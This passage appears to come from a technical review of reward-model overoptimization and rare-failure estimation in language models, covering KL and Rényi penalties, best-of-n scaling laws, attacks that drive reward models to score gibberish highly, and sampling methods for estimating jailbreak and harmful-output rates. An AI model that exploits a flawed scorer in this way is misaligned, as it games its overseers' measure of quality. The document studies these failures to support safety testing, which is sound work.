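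Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which true value and error are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit. As β goes to zero, the average true value of the optimal model grows without limit. There is a short way to see why. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy score. Since U is true value plus error, the factor splits into one part for each. With independence, the part for error has no effect on the distribution of true value, which shifts exactly as it would under a perfect scorer. (The optimum has to exist for this to work. With an exponential tail it stops existing once β falls below a certain level, so the limit applies to lighter tails such as the normal.)

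### Would training find these outputs?

As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, the first three theorems show that certain models exist, but not that training produces them. They think training with a fixed β is more likely to make proxy score and divergence both grow very large, in which case true value might grow too.

They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a target. They argue informally that a model can adjust three things: the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the average score but use up some of the allowed divergence. To stay at the target, the model can exploit the scorer less often or let the quality of its ordinary outputs fall. Once exploits supply most of the score, that loss of quality lowers the average much less.

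To look for the effect, Kwa and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters. A reward model's score served as the true value, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to move the KL divergence towards a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later "the" dominated the text, and the proxy score passed a billion. The trained model was cruder than the models in the theorems, which leave nearly all outputs unchanged. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the scores would have prevented it.

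The scorer in that experiment rewarded an ordinary word, so training found it immediately. Rarer exploits are harder to find, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model produces during training. A run that samples ten million outputs from the base distribution has a 1% chance of including a given one-in-a-billion output. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that first presented these theorems, similarly objected that training would have to produce some of the extreme outputs, and that their enormous scores should make them easy to catch. The post's author agreed and softened the wording about how hard such failures are to detect, but still worried about future training methods that people may not be able to monitor this way.

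Real optimizers have the least advantage over independent sampling when only the complete exploit earns a high score. Suppose an output depends on nine independent choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being correct. If only the full combination raises the score, training gets no useful signal until it samples all nine together, which takes about a billion samples on average. If each correct choice raises the score a little, training can learn them one by one and may find the same output in only hundreds of samples. Whether training reaches an output therefore depends more on the scores of the partly correct outputs along the way than on the output's probability under the base distribution.

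### Directed search against reward models

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that scored highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, by repeatedly replacing tokens to raise the score. One text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 7B-chat, the language model they used as a base. Llama 2 would produce that text about once in 10^582 samples, far too rarely for sampling to find it.

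The text scored 2.24, compared with about −0.33 for the base model's ordinary output. A model that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base model would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from it, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best of n has the same divergence with about 1.7 million candidates, and Kwa and colleagues point out that selecting high scorers would raise the average far more. Searching further into improbable text gained very little in this experiment, though they acknowledge that a more powerful search might have found higher scores.

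Later work did find much higher scores, with newer reward models as targets. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce high-scoring strings that were not natural language. They call the attack TOMPA. It needs only the scores, without access to the reward model's internals, and they applied no KL penalty. These are the average scores in two versions of the attack, each against two reward models:

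| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Trained gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In the second version of the attack on it, all 800 test outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

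Sampling random strings would not have produced scores close to those of the trained outputs. For each prompt, the highest and lowest scores among eight random strings differed by about 1.8 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. If those scores are roughly normal, the best of a million random strings would score around zero. The trained outputs scored more than 50 of these standard deviations above the random average.

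Training had something to build on in the second version, because about 1% of the outputs already beat the GPT-5 answer before it began, although the average score was −18.2. Training then raised the average to 43.8. In the first version, the high score depended on the full length of the string. Outputs cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, and the last 256 tokens raised the average above 30. The fault therefore involved a long pattern that a blind search would be unlikely to assemble.

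These results show that a reward model can give its highest scores to outputs that are far from good. They don't show that ordinary training produces such outputs, because the attack deliberately moved the outputs outside natural language and removed the penalty for straying. A developer would also notice gibberish immediately.

Some scorers resist directed search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Adding 100 optimized tokens raised one model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens worked on problems from a different exam. With another model, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The suggested reason is that this model scored each solution by its weakest step, and tokens that raised one step's score lowered another's.

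### Penalizing large increases in probability

One remedy is to penalize Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P^α Q^(1−α),

where P is the new distribution, Q is the original, and the sum runs over all outputs. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence, and it never falls as α rises.

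Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to 1% gives an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, compared with 0.29 for best of 2. The KL divergence is smaller for the first change, at 0.15 nats, than for best of 2, at 0.19.

Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the best model under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α. It gives zero probability to outputs that score below a threshold t, and multiplies the probability of an output with score r above t by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2, an output 20 points above the threshold gets twice the boost of one 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get e^10, or about 22,000, times the boost. Extreme scores therefore have much less influence under the Rényi limit than under the KL penalty.

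They also prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the average proxy score for all sub-Weibull tails, including heavy ones. This bound does not shrink to zero with the divergence, so it is of little use for very small changes. A simpler inequality gives a bound that does shrink to zero, and it also covers power laws with a finite standard deviation. If D is the Rényi divergence of order 2, the average of a quantity with standard deviation σ can move by at most σ√(e^D − 1), which is about 0.4σ when D is 0.15. The same limit applies to true value, so it also caps how much worse the model can become on average, but neither result guarantees that the model gets better.

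Zhang, Li and colleagues then compared the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and judging its outputs with a larger reward model. To make the tail heavier without changing the ranking, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed as training continued, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and then levelled off.

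A second experiment used a TOMPA-style attack, with another reward model as an independent check. Under the KL penalty, the target's score kept rising while the check score rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and gradually stabilized.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The independent judge was another reward model in both experiments, and in the second it scored strings that may have been meaningless. The comparison also kept β at 1. Since Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, a higher order penalizes any given change at least as heavily as a lower one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the model closer to where it started, which a stronger KL penalty might also have done.

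*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also suggests capping how much more likely any action can become, much as a quantilizer does, or bounding the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can cause its own errors. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

### Best of n and reinforcement learning compared

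Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic comparison of the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true values. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

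With both methods, true value rose at first and later declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the average gain in true value:

- d(α − βd) for best of n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. They are unrelated to the Rényi order and the penalty strength. For best of n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

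In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best of n did for the same effect, measured by KL divergence. This held both while true value was rising and while it was falling. Best of n stays close to the original model, but each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the score. They conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization in different methods.

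The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning, the more directed method, initially gained less true value per point of proxy score but peaked at a higher true value than best of n. Achieving that higher value depended on stopping the optimization in time.

A KL penalty didn't help in their setting. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true value, so it had only the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

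Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true value at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimization. The amount of data used to train the reward model mattered more than the language model's size. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that number, more data gave higher true values and a smaller Goodhart effect.

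Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because true value would then keep rising with the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and true value, but they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. The large reward model had the same architecture as the small ones, so the experiment would also miss any errors they shared.

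The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure the quality these methods produced, and the formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Quality therefore still rose and then fell without a separate reward model.

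More recent work asks how much true value any optimizer could gain from a limited set of human judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true values of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If the data consist of M comparisons and the divergence is at most K nats, they prove that the average gain in true value is at most

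σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. The optimizer can't expect to do better than the best relevant response among those 2M, however powerful its search is. Extra search can still raise the proxy score, but beyond this limit the additional points are error.

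The limit rises slowly with the amount of data. When data is the constraint, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the possible gain by only about 40%. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true values and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true value grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

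Best of n gave nearly the same results as an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This doesn't show that real training has the same reach, because the idealized version only reweighted a fixed pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and could never produce a response that sampling had missed. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual training to future work.

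## How are one-in-a-billion failures found and their probability estimated?

Guided search can reach outcomes that random sampling would almost never produce. Safety testers use it to look for rare failures, but they usually also want to know how likely those failures are in ordinary use. Even tiny probabilities matter at the scale of current AI products. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per message would happen two or three times a day.

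The simplest way to estimate a failure's probability p is to draw N cases from the base distribution and calculate the fraction that fail. For small p, the standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(Np) as a fraction of p. Reducing this relative error to ε takes about 1/(pε²) draws. If p is 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10%, that is 10¹¹ draws, which would contain about a hundred failures. If a smaller test finds no failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N.

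Plain sampling can require too many trials even for failures much more common than one in a billion. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need more than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

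### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let b(x) be the probability of case x under the base distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Each failure then counts b(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · b(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if case x fails and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes some failure a million times as likely, that failure counts for only a millionth. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average for any proposal that gives every possible failure some probability.

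Suppose a system fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 6, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the proposal is a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, half of all draws fail. A draw of x has weight e^(18 − 6x), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ when x is 6. About 700 draws give a relative standard error of 10%, while plain sampling needs about 10¹¹.

The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p, but practical methods try to approximate it.

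The estimate can be far too low if the proposal overlooks some failures. Suppose the same system also fails when the quantity is below −4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal centred on 6 produces such a value about once in 10²³ draws. A tester who makes 700 draws would therefore report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, give or take 10%, when the true figure is about 32,000 times higher. The formula is still right on average, because such a draw would have a weight of about 10¹⁸. But the tester will almost certainly never get one, so the weights will look well behaved and the standard error will be small.

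This is why estimating a failure's probability is harder than finding one example of it. The estimate has to cover every region that contributes much to the total. Taking a tenth of the draws from the base distribution would limit every weight to 10, but 70 such draws would still almost certainly miss the failures below −4. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside importance sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of sampling and protects against overlooking failures common enough for plain sampling to find.

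### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each case came to failing, and a family of possible proposals, such as normal distributions with different means. Each round draws cases from the current proposal and sets a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous cases pass, perhaps a tenth of them. It then fits the next proposal to the cases that passed, weighted by b(x)/q(x). The rounds repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level. The fit estimates which member of the family has the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. In the example with a threshold of 6, this takes four rounds, which move the proposal's mean from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 6.2.

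*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a self-driving car on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. Each simulation had about 500 parameters, including the vehicles' starting positions and the behaviour of their drivers. The score was the shortest time to a collision. The method shifted sampling toward simulations in which the other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

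That is a modest gain, and the rarest events in this experiment had probabilities near 10⁻⁵, far from one in a billion. The estimates were also lower than those from plain sampling at seven of the eight danger thresholds. This might be noise, since the results at different thresholds were not independent, but a proposal that undersampled some kinds of accident would produce the same pattern. Importance sampling becomes less reliable with many variables because the weight is a product of one ratio per variable, so small mismatches compound. O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict the range of proposals to keep the weights stable.

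### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids weights by breaking one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. Let s be a score that reaches L_K at failure, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be lower levels on the way there. Then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The adaptive version works as follows:

1. Draw N cases from the base distribution and score them.
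2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth reach.
3. Discard the other cases, and copy the survivors at random until there are N cases again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it below the level. A further rule for accepting changes, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed like base-distribution cases above the level.
5. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the new cases reach, and continue until the level reaches failure. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each level.

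Nine levels with a pass rate of 0.1 reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With N draws per level, the squared relative error of each estimated fraction is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, and nine of these add up to 81/N. A relative error of 10% therefore requires N = 8,100, or about 73,000 draws across all levels. Plain sampling needs over a million times as many draws for the same relative error.

This count assumes that every level starts with independent cases, but in practice most of the evaluations go into making the copies independent. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used 10,000 cases and attempted 1,000 changes to each at every level. With those settings, nine levels would take about 80 million evaluations instead of 73,000, which is still over a thousand times fewer than 10¹¹.

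One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail for some input. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs per property found no failure for eight of the 172, while splitting found failures for all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

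Splitting can overlook failures too. If most failures are reached through low-scoring cases, the early levels discard those cases. The survivors may also descend from a few ancestors that all lead to the same kind of failure.

### When nothing warns of failure

Both the cross-entropy method and splitting need a score that rises as failure gets closer. If the only information is whether a case failed, neither method can tell which of the other cases came closer to failing. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem because they recorded only whether the humanoid fell or a simulated car crashed.

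They solved it by using earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then concentrated their tests of the final agent on these. In the median case, finding a first failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction was smaller for estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, which took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

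The approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, so it could miss a new kind of failure that developed late in training. *SCARCE* (2026) also tries to avoid relying on a hand-picked score. It estimates the chance of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) across a fleet of models and learns the intermediate levels from data.

### Rare outputs of language models

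Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied these ideas to language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token when the input was random text, such as shuffled Python tokens. They selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times.

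Two of their methods were forms of importance sampling, which used gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. Another method needed no examples of the rare output. It split the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token, into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this recombination method.

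*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ranked the methods differently on the same models and inputs. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which turned such zeros into positive estimates. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, the recombination method did better, although it tended to overestimate.

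Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low, which they traced to the method's assumption about the tails of the activations. A tendency to overestimate is an advantage in uses where missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm. The comparison is uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about half.

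Other work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often a model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an unsafe version of the model as the proposal, created by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes refusals less likely. The cross-entropy method was used to choose the settings. The results matched those of plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

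They also found that the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74% of them. Errors by the model that judged the answers may account for some of this increase. A judge with a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests.

Liu and colleagues instead apply splitting to partly written answers. Their method pauses the model at intervals and uses its activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, so a rare beginning that seems likely to lead to harm gets many copies. Each copy carries a weight, and copying leaves each group's total weight unchanged. The copies diverge without artificial changes because the model samples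 new tokens for each one. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, and a single run can then still miss a rare failure.

### From a small test to deployment

A developer may have only a thousand test prompts but expect millions after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to extrapolate. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail:

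log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. The line corresponds to the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution, so the forecast depends on the tail having that shape.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in prompts, and the method assumes this pattern continues. The highest elicitation probability should then be around 10⁻³ among 10,000 prompts and 3% among 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but the trend would already indicate the risk at larger scales.

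Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts asked for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and the models were versions of Claude from 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

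The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. The experiments also covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they don't show how well the method would work for billions of prompts or after users invent new kinds of jailbreak.

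Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any answer that the judge classifies as harmful. They used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 prompts to accurately predict the worst risks in the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large and reworded versions of the same request appeared in both.

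### Rare is not the same as hard to find

With a good score to guide it, splitting can reach much rarer events with relatively few extra draws. In the ideal case, estimating a probability of 10⁻ᵏ with a 10% error takes about 900k² draws. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ then takes about four times as many draws, from 73,000 to about 290,000, while plain sampling would need a billion times as many, from 10¹¹ to 10²⁰. Splitting also produces examples of the failure along the way.

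An outcome's probability can also be easy to calculate even when an input that produces it is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Treating the function as random gives any particular output a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. But finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, because a near miss doesn't help in choosing the next input to try.

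Slightly rewording a request can do more to find a rare failure than repeating the request many times. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of answering one request for ways to demean someone because of their gender. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings had a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Repeating the original request would take about 200 billion attempts on average to succeed, while trying each rewording 1,000 times would give at least a 78% chance of success within 25,000 attempts. The first estimate may be far too low, since Angell and colleagues could check their method against only 10,000 plain samples per request. But even if the true chance were one in a million, the most effective rewording would have raised it by a factor of 1,500.

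The n-times limit on best of n therefore doesn't apply when someone rewords the prompt, or when a search such as splitting builds on its best candidates. But testers choose a score that rises as failure approaches, whereas an ordinary optimizer raises its proxy score, which may lead to harmless outputs.

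## What do measurements on real reward models show?

Selection does harm when the base distribution contains bad candidates and the proxy scores some of them near the top. To find out how often reward models do this, researchers have scored large samples of ordinary model outputs. Some looked at the shape of the score distribution, and others checked whether the highest-scoring answers were right. The two approaches can give opposite impressions of the same reward model.

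### Reading a tail from a sample

The simplest tool is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted scores against a reference distribution's values at the same ranks. If the scores follow the reference distribution, up to a shift and a change of units, the points form a straight line. On a normal plot, the points curve upwards at the right-hand end if the upper tail is heavier than a normal tail. Exponential scores also do this, so an upward curve isn't enough to call a tail heavy. An exponential plot helps to distinguish exponential tails from heavy ones, because a heavy-tailed sample keeps getting steeper on it.

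The plots are least reliable at the highest scores, which matter most. In a sample of exponential scores with mean 1, the top score beats the runner-up by more than 3 about one time in 20, whatever the sample size, and that gap can easily be mistaken for evidence of a heavy tail. Pooling scores from different prompts can also mislead. If scores are normally distributed within each prompt and one prompt in 100 has five times the usual spread, those high-spread prompts supply nearly all the extreme scores in the pool. Best of n compares only candidates for the same prompt, so the pooled tail may be irrelevant to it.

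The *Hill estimator* puts a number on a power-law tail. Sort the scores from the highest down as S₁, S₂ and so on, and choose how many of them, k, to count as the tail. The estimate of the shape parameter ξ is

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ log(Sᵢ / Sₖ₊₁),

and 1/ξ̂ estimates the tail index. For an exact power law, the standard error is ξ/√k, or 10% of the true value when k is 100. Since nobody knows where the tail begins, researchers usually plot the estimate against k and look for a level stretch.

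The Hill estimator gives a positive estimate for any sample of positive scores, even a light-tailed one. Applied to the top 1% of a large exponential sample with mean 1, it averages about 0.18, which would mean a power law with index 5.5. The estimate also depends on where zero is, so adding 5 to every score in that sample lowers it to about 0.095. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, which leave the zero point arbitrary. If the top scores are negative, the estimate is meaningless.

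Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution avoids both problems. The analyst picks a threshold, takes the amounts by which scores exceed it, and finds the shape ξ and scale σ that make those excesses most likely. Adding a constant to every score leaves ξ and σ unchanged, and ξ can come out as zero or negative. However, the estimate of ξ is imprecise, with a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. The top 1% of 10,000 scores gives 100 excesses, so if the true ξ is zero, estimates from −0.2 to 0.2 are unsurprising. The score that one candidate in a million exceeds would lie 4σ above the threshold if ξ were −0.2 and 27σ above it if ξ were 0.2. The fit can also be biased. For the top 1% of a normal sample, ξ tends to come out around −0.1, which implies a maximum score about six standard deviations above the mean, although a normal distribution has no upper limit.

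No method can detect a fault that never appears in the sample. If a bug affects one output in 10,000, a sample of 16,000 outputs has a 20% chance of missing it.

### Light-tailed scores

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had written, each starting from five random tokens.

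The OpenAssistant model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. The Llama texts showed no sign of a heavy tail, since the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never levelled off. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed around 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues considered this estimate consistent with a light tail. That is reasonable, because exponential scores can produce a similar number. They gave more weight to the Llama texts because Llama is a more sensible base model than a generator of random tokens.

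Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. True value and error could both be heavy-tailed if they offset each other, although the researchers consider this unusual. Even light-tailed errors guarantee good selection only if they are independent of true value, and the researchers say this assumption seems to fail in practice.

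Later results support that caution. When Yu and colleagues used an OpenAssistant reward model of about the same size to choose among answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79% and fell to 72% with 512 candidates. In tests by Gui and colleagues, Starling 7B-alpha was one of the worst at selecting computer programs. In both cases, a reassuring plot of the scores would have been a poor guide to how well the reward model selects.

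### Right and wrong answers scored separately

On problems with checkable answers, researchers can plot the scores of right and wrong answers separately. Yano and colleagues did this with an existing collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. The collection has 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench 2.

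The detailed statistics cover three sets of answers: Llama 3 8B's answers to GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and Llama 3 8B's and Pythia 12B's answers to MATH (harder problems). In all 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers, right answers had the higher average score. In 16 of them, wrong answers' scores had the larger variance. Both exceptions involved the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B.

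Right answers had the higher average score on 89% of individual problems. On 71%, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the wider spread. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy on those problems would first rise and then fall towards zero as n grew. Yano and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that selection often goes wrong in practice.

Their own accuracy figures suggest a milder conclusion, at least for searches of realistic size. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the scorer, accuracy over the whole collection rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. Some of the declines may begin only in larger searches, and gains on other problems may hide some of them. Variance is also a poor measure of the upper tail when scores are skewed. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a long lower tail under all six reward models. Wrong answers with very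 low scores increase the variance but can't be selected by the search.

Pythia's answers to MATH problems show the more dangerous pattern. Under four of the six reward models, the scores of wrong answers were clearly skewed towards the high side. Yano and colleagues ran a goodness-of-fit test on each problem. For wrong answers scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the normal distribution passed on 9% of problems. Student's t-distribution, which allows heavier tails on both sides, did no better, but a skewed normal distribution passed on 41%. This suggests that the scores departed from normality mainly through skew rather than heavy tails. However, the test uses all the scores, so a distribution can pass even if it fits the top ten badly.

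### Why the shape of the scores says so little

How well best of n works depends on how good the answers at each rank are, which can't be measured without labels for at least some of them. Suppose two reward models both produce normally distributed scores, but the first puts only right answers in its top 1% and the second puts only wrong ones there. Every quantile plot, Hill estimate and Pareto fit would look the same for both, yet best of 1,000 would almost always choose a right answer with the first model and a wrong one with the second.

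Gui and colleagues therefore measured the labelled tail directly. They used a public collection of answers to prompts in five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers came from four models released in 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Thirteen reward models scored the answers in each task, giving 65 task and reward model pairs. For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32.

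In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming task, MBPP+:

| Reward model | Right program outscores wrong one | Top four compared with average (points) | Best n, up to 32 | Accuracy lost between best n and 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
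| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The results for the Skywork model and the smaller InternLM2 model are statistically uncertain. Size was no protection, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

For the last four reward models in the table, the best number of candidates was one, so choosing a program at random beat any selection by score. When comparing a right program with a wrong one, these models scored the wrong one higher more than half the time. Unlike a one-in-a-million exploit, errors this common can't be avoided by keeping the search small, because selection makes results worse with as few as two candidates. But they are easy to find with a modest number of labelled answers.

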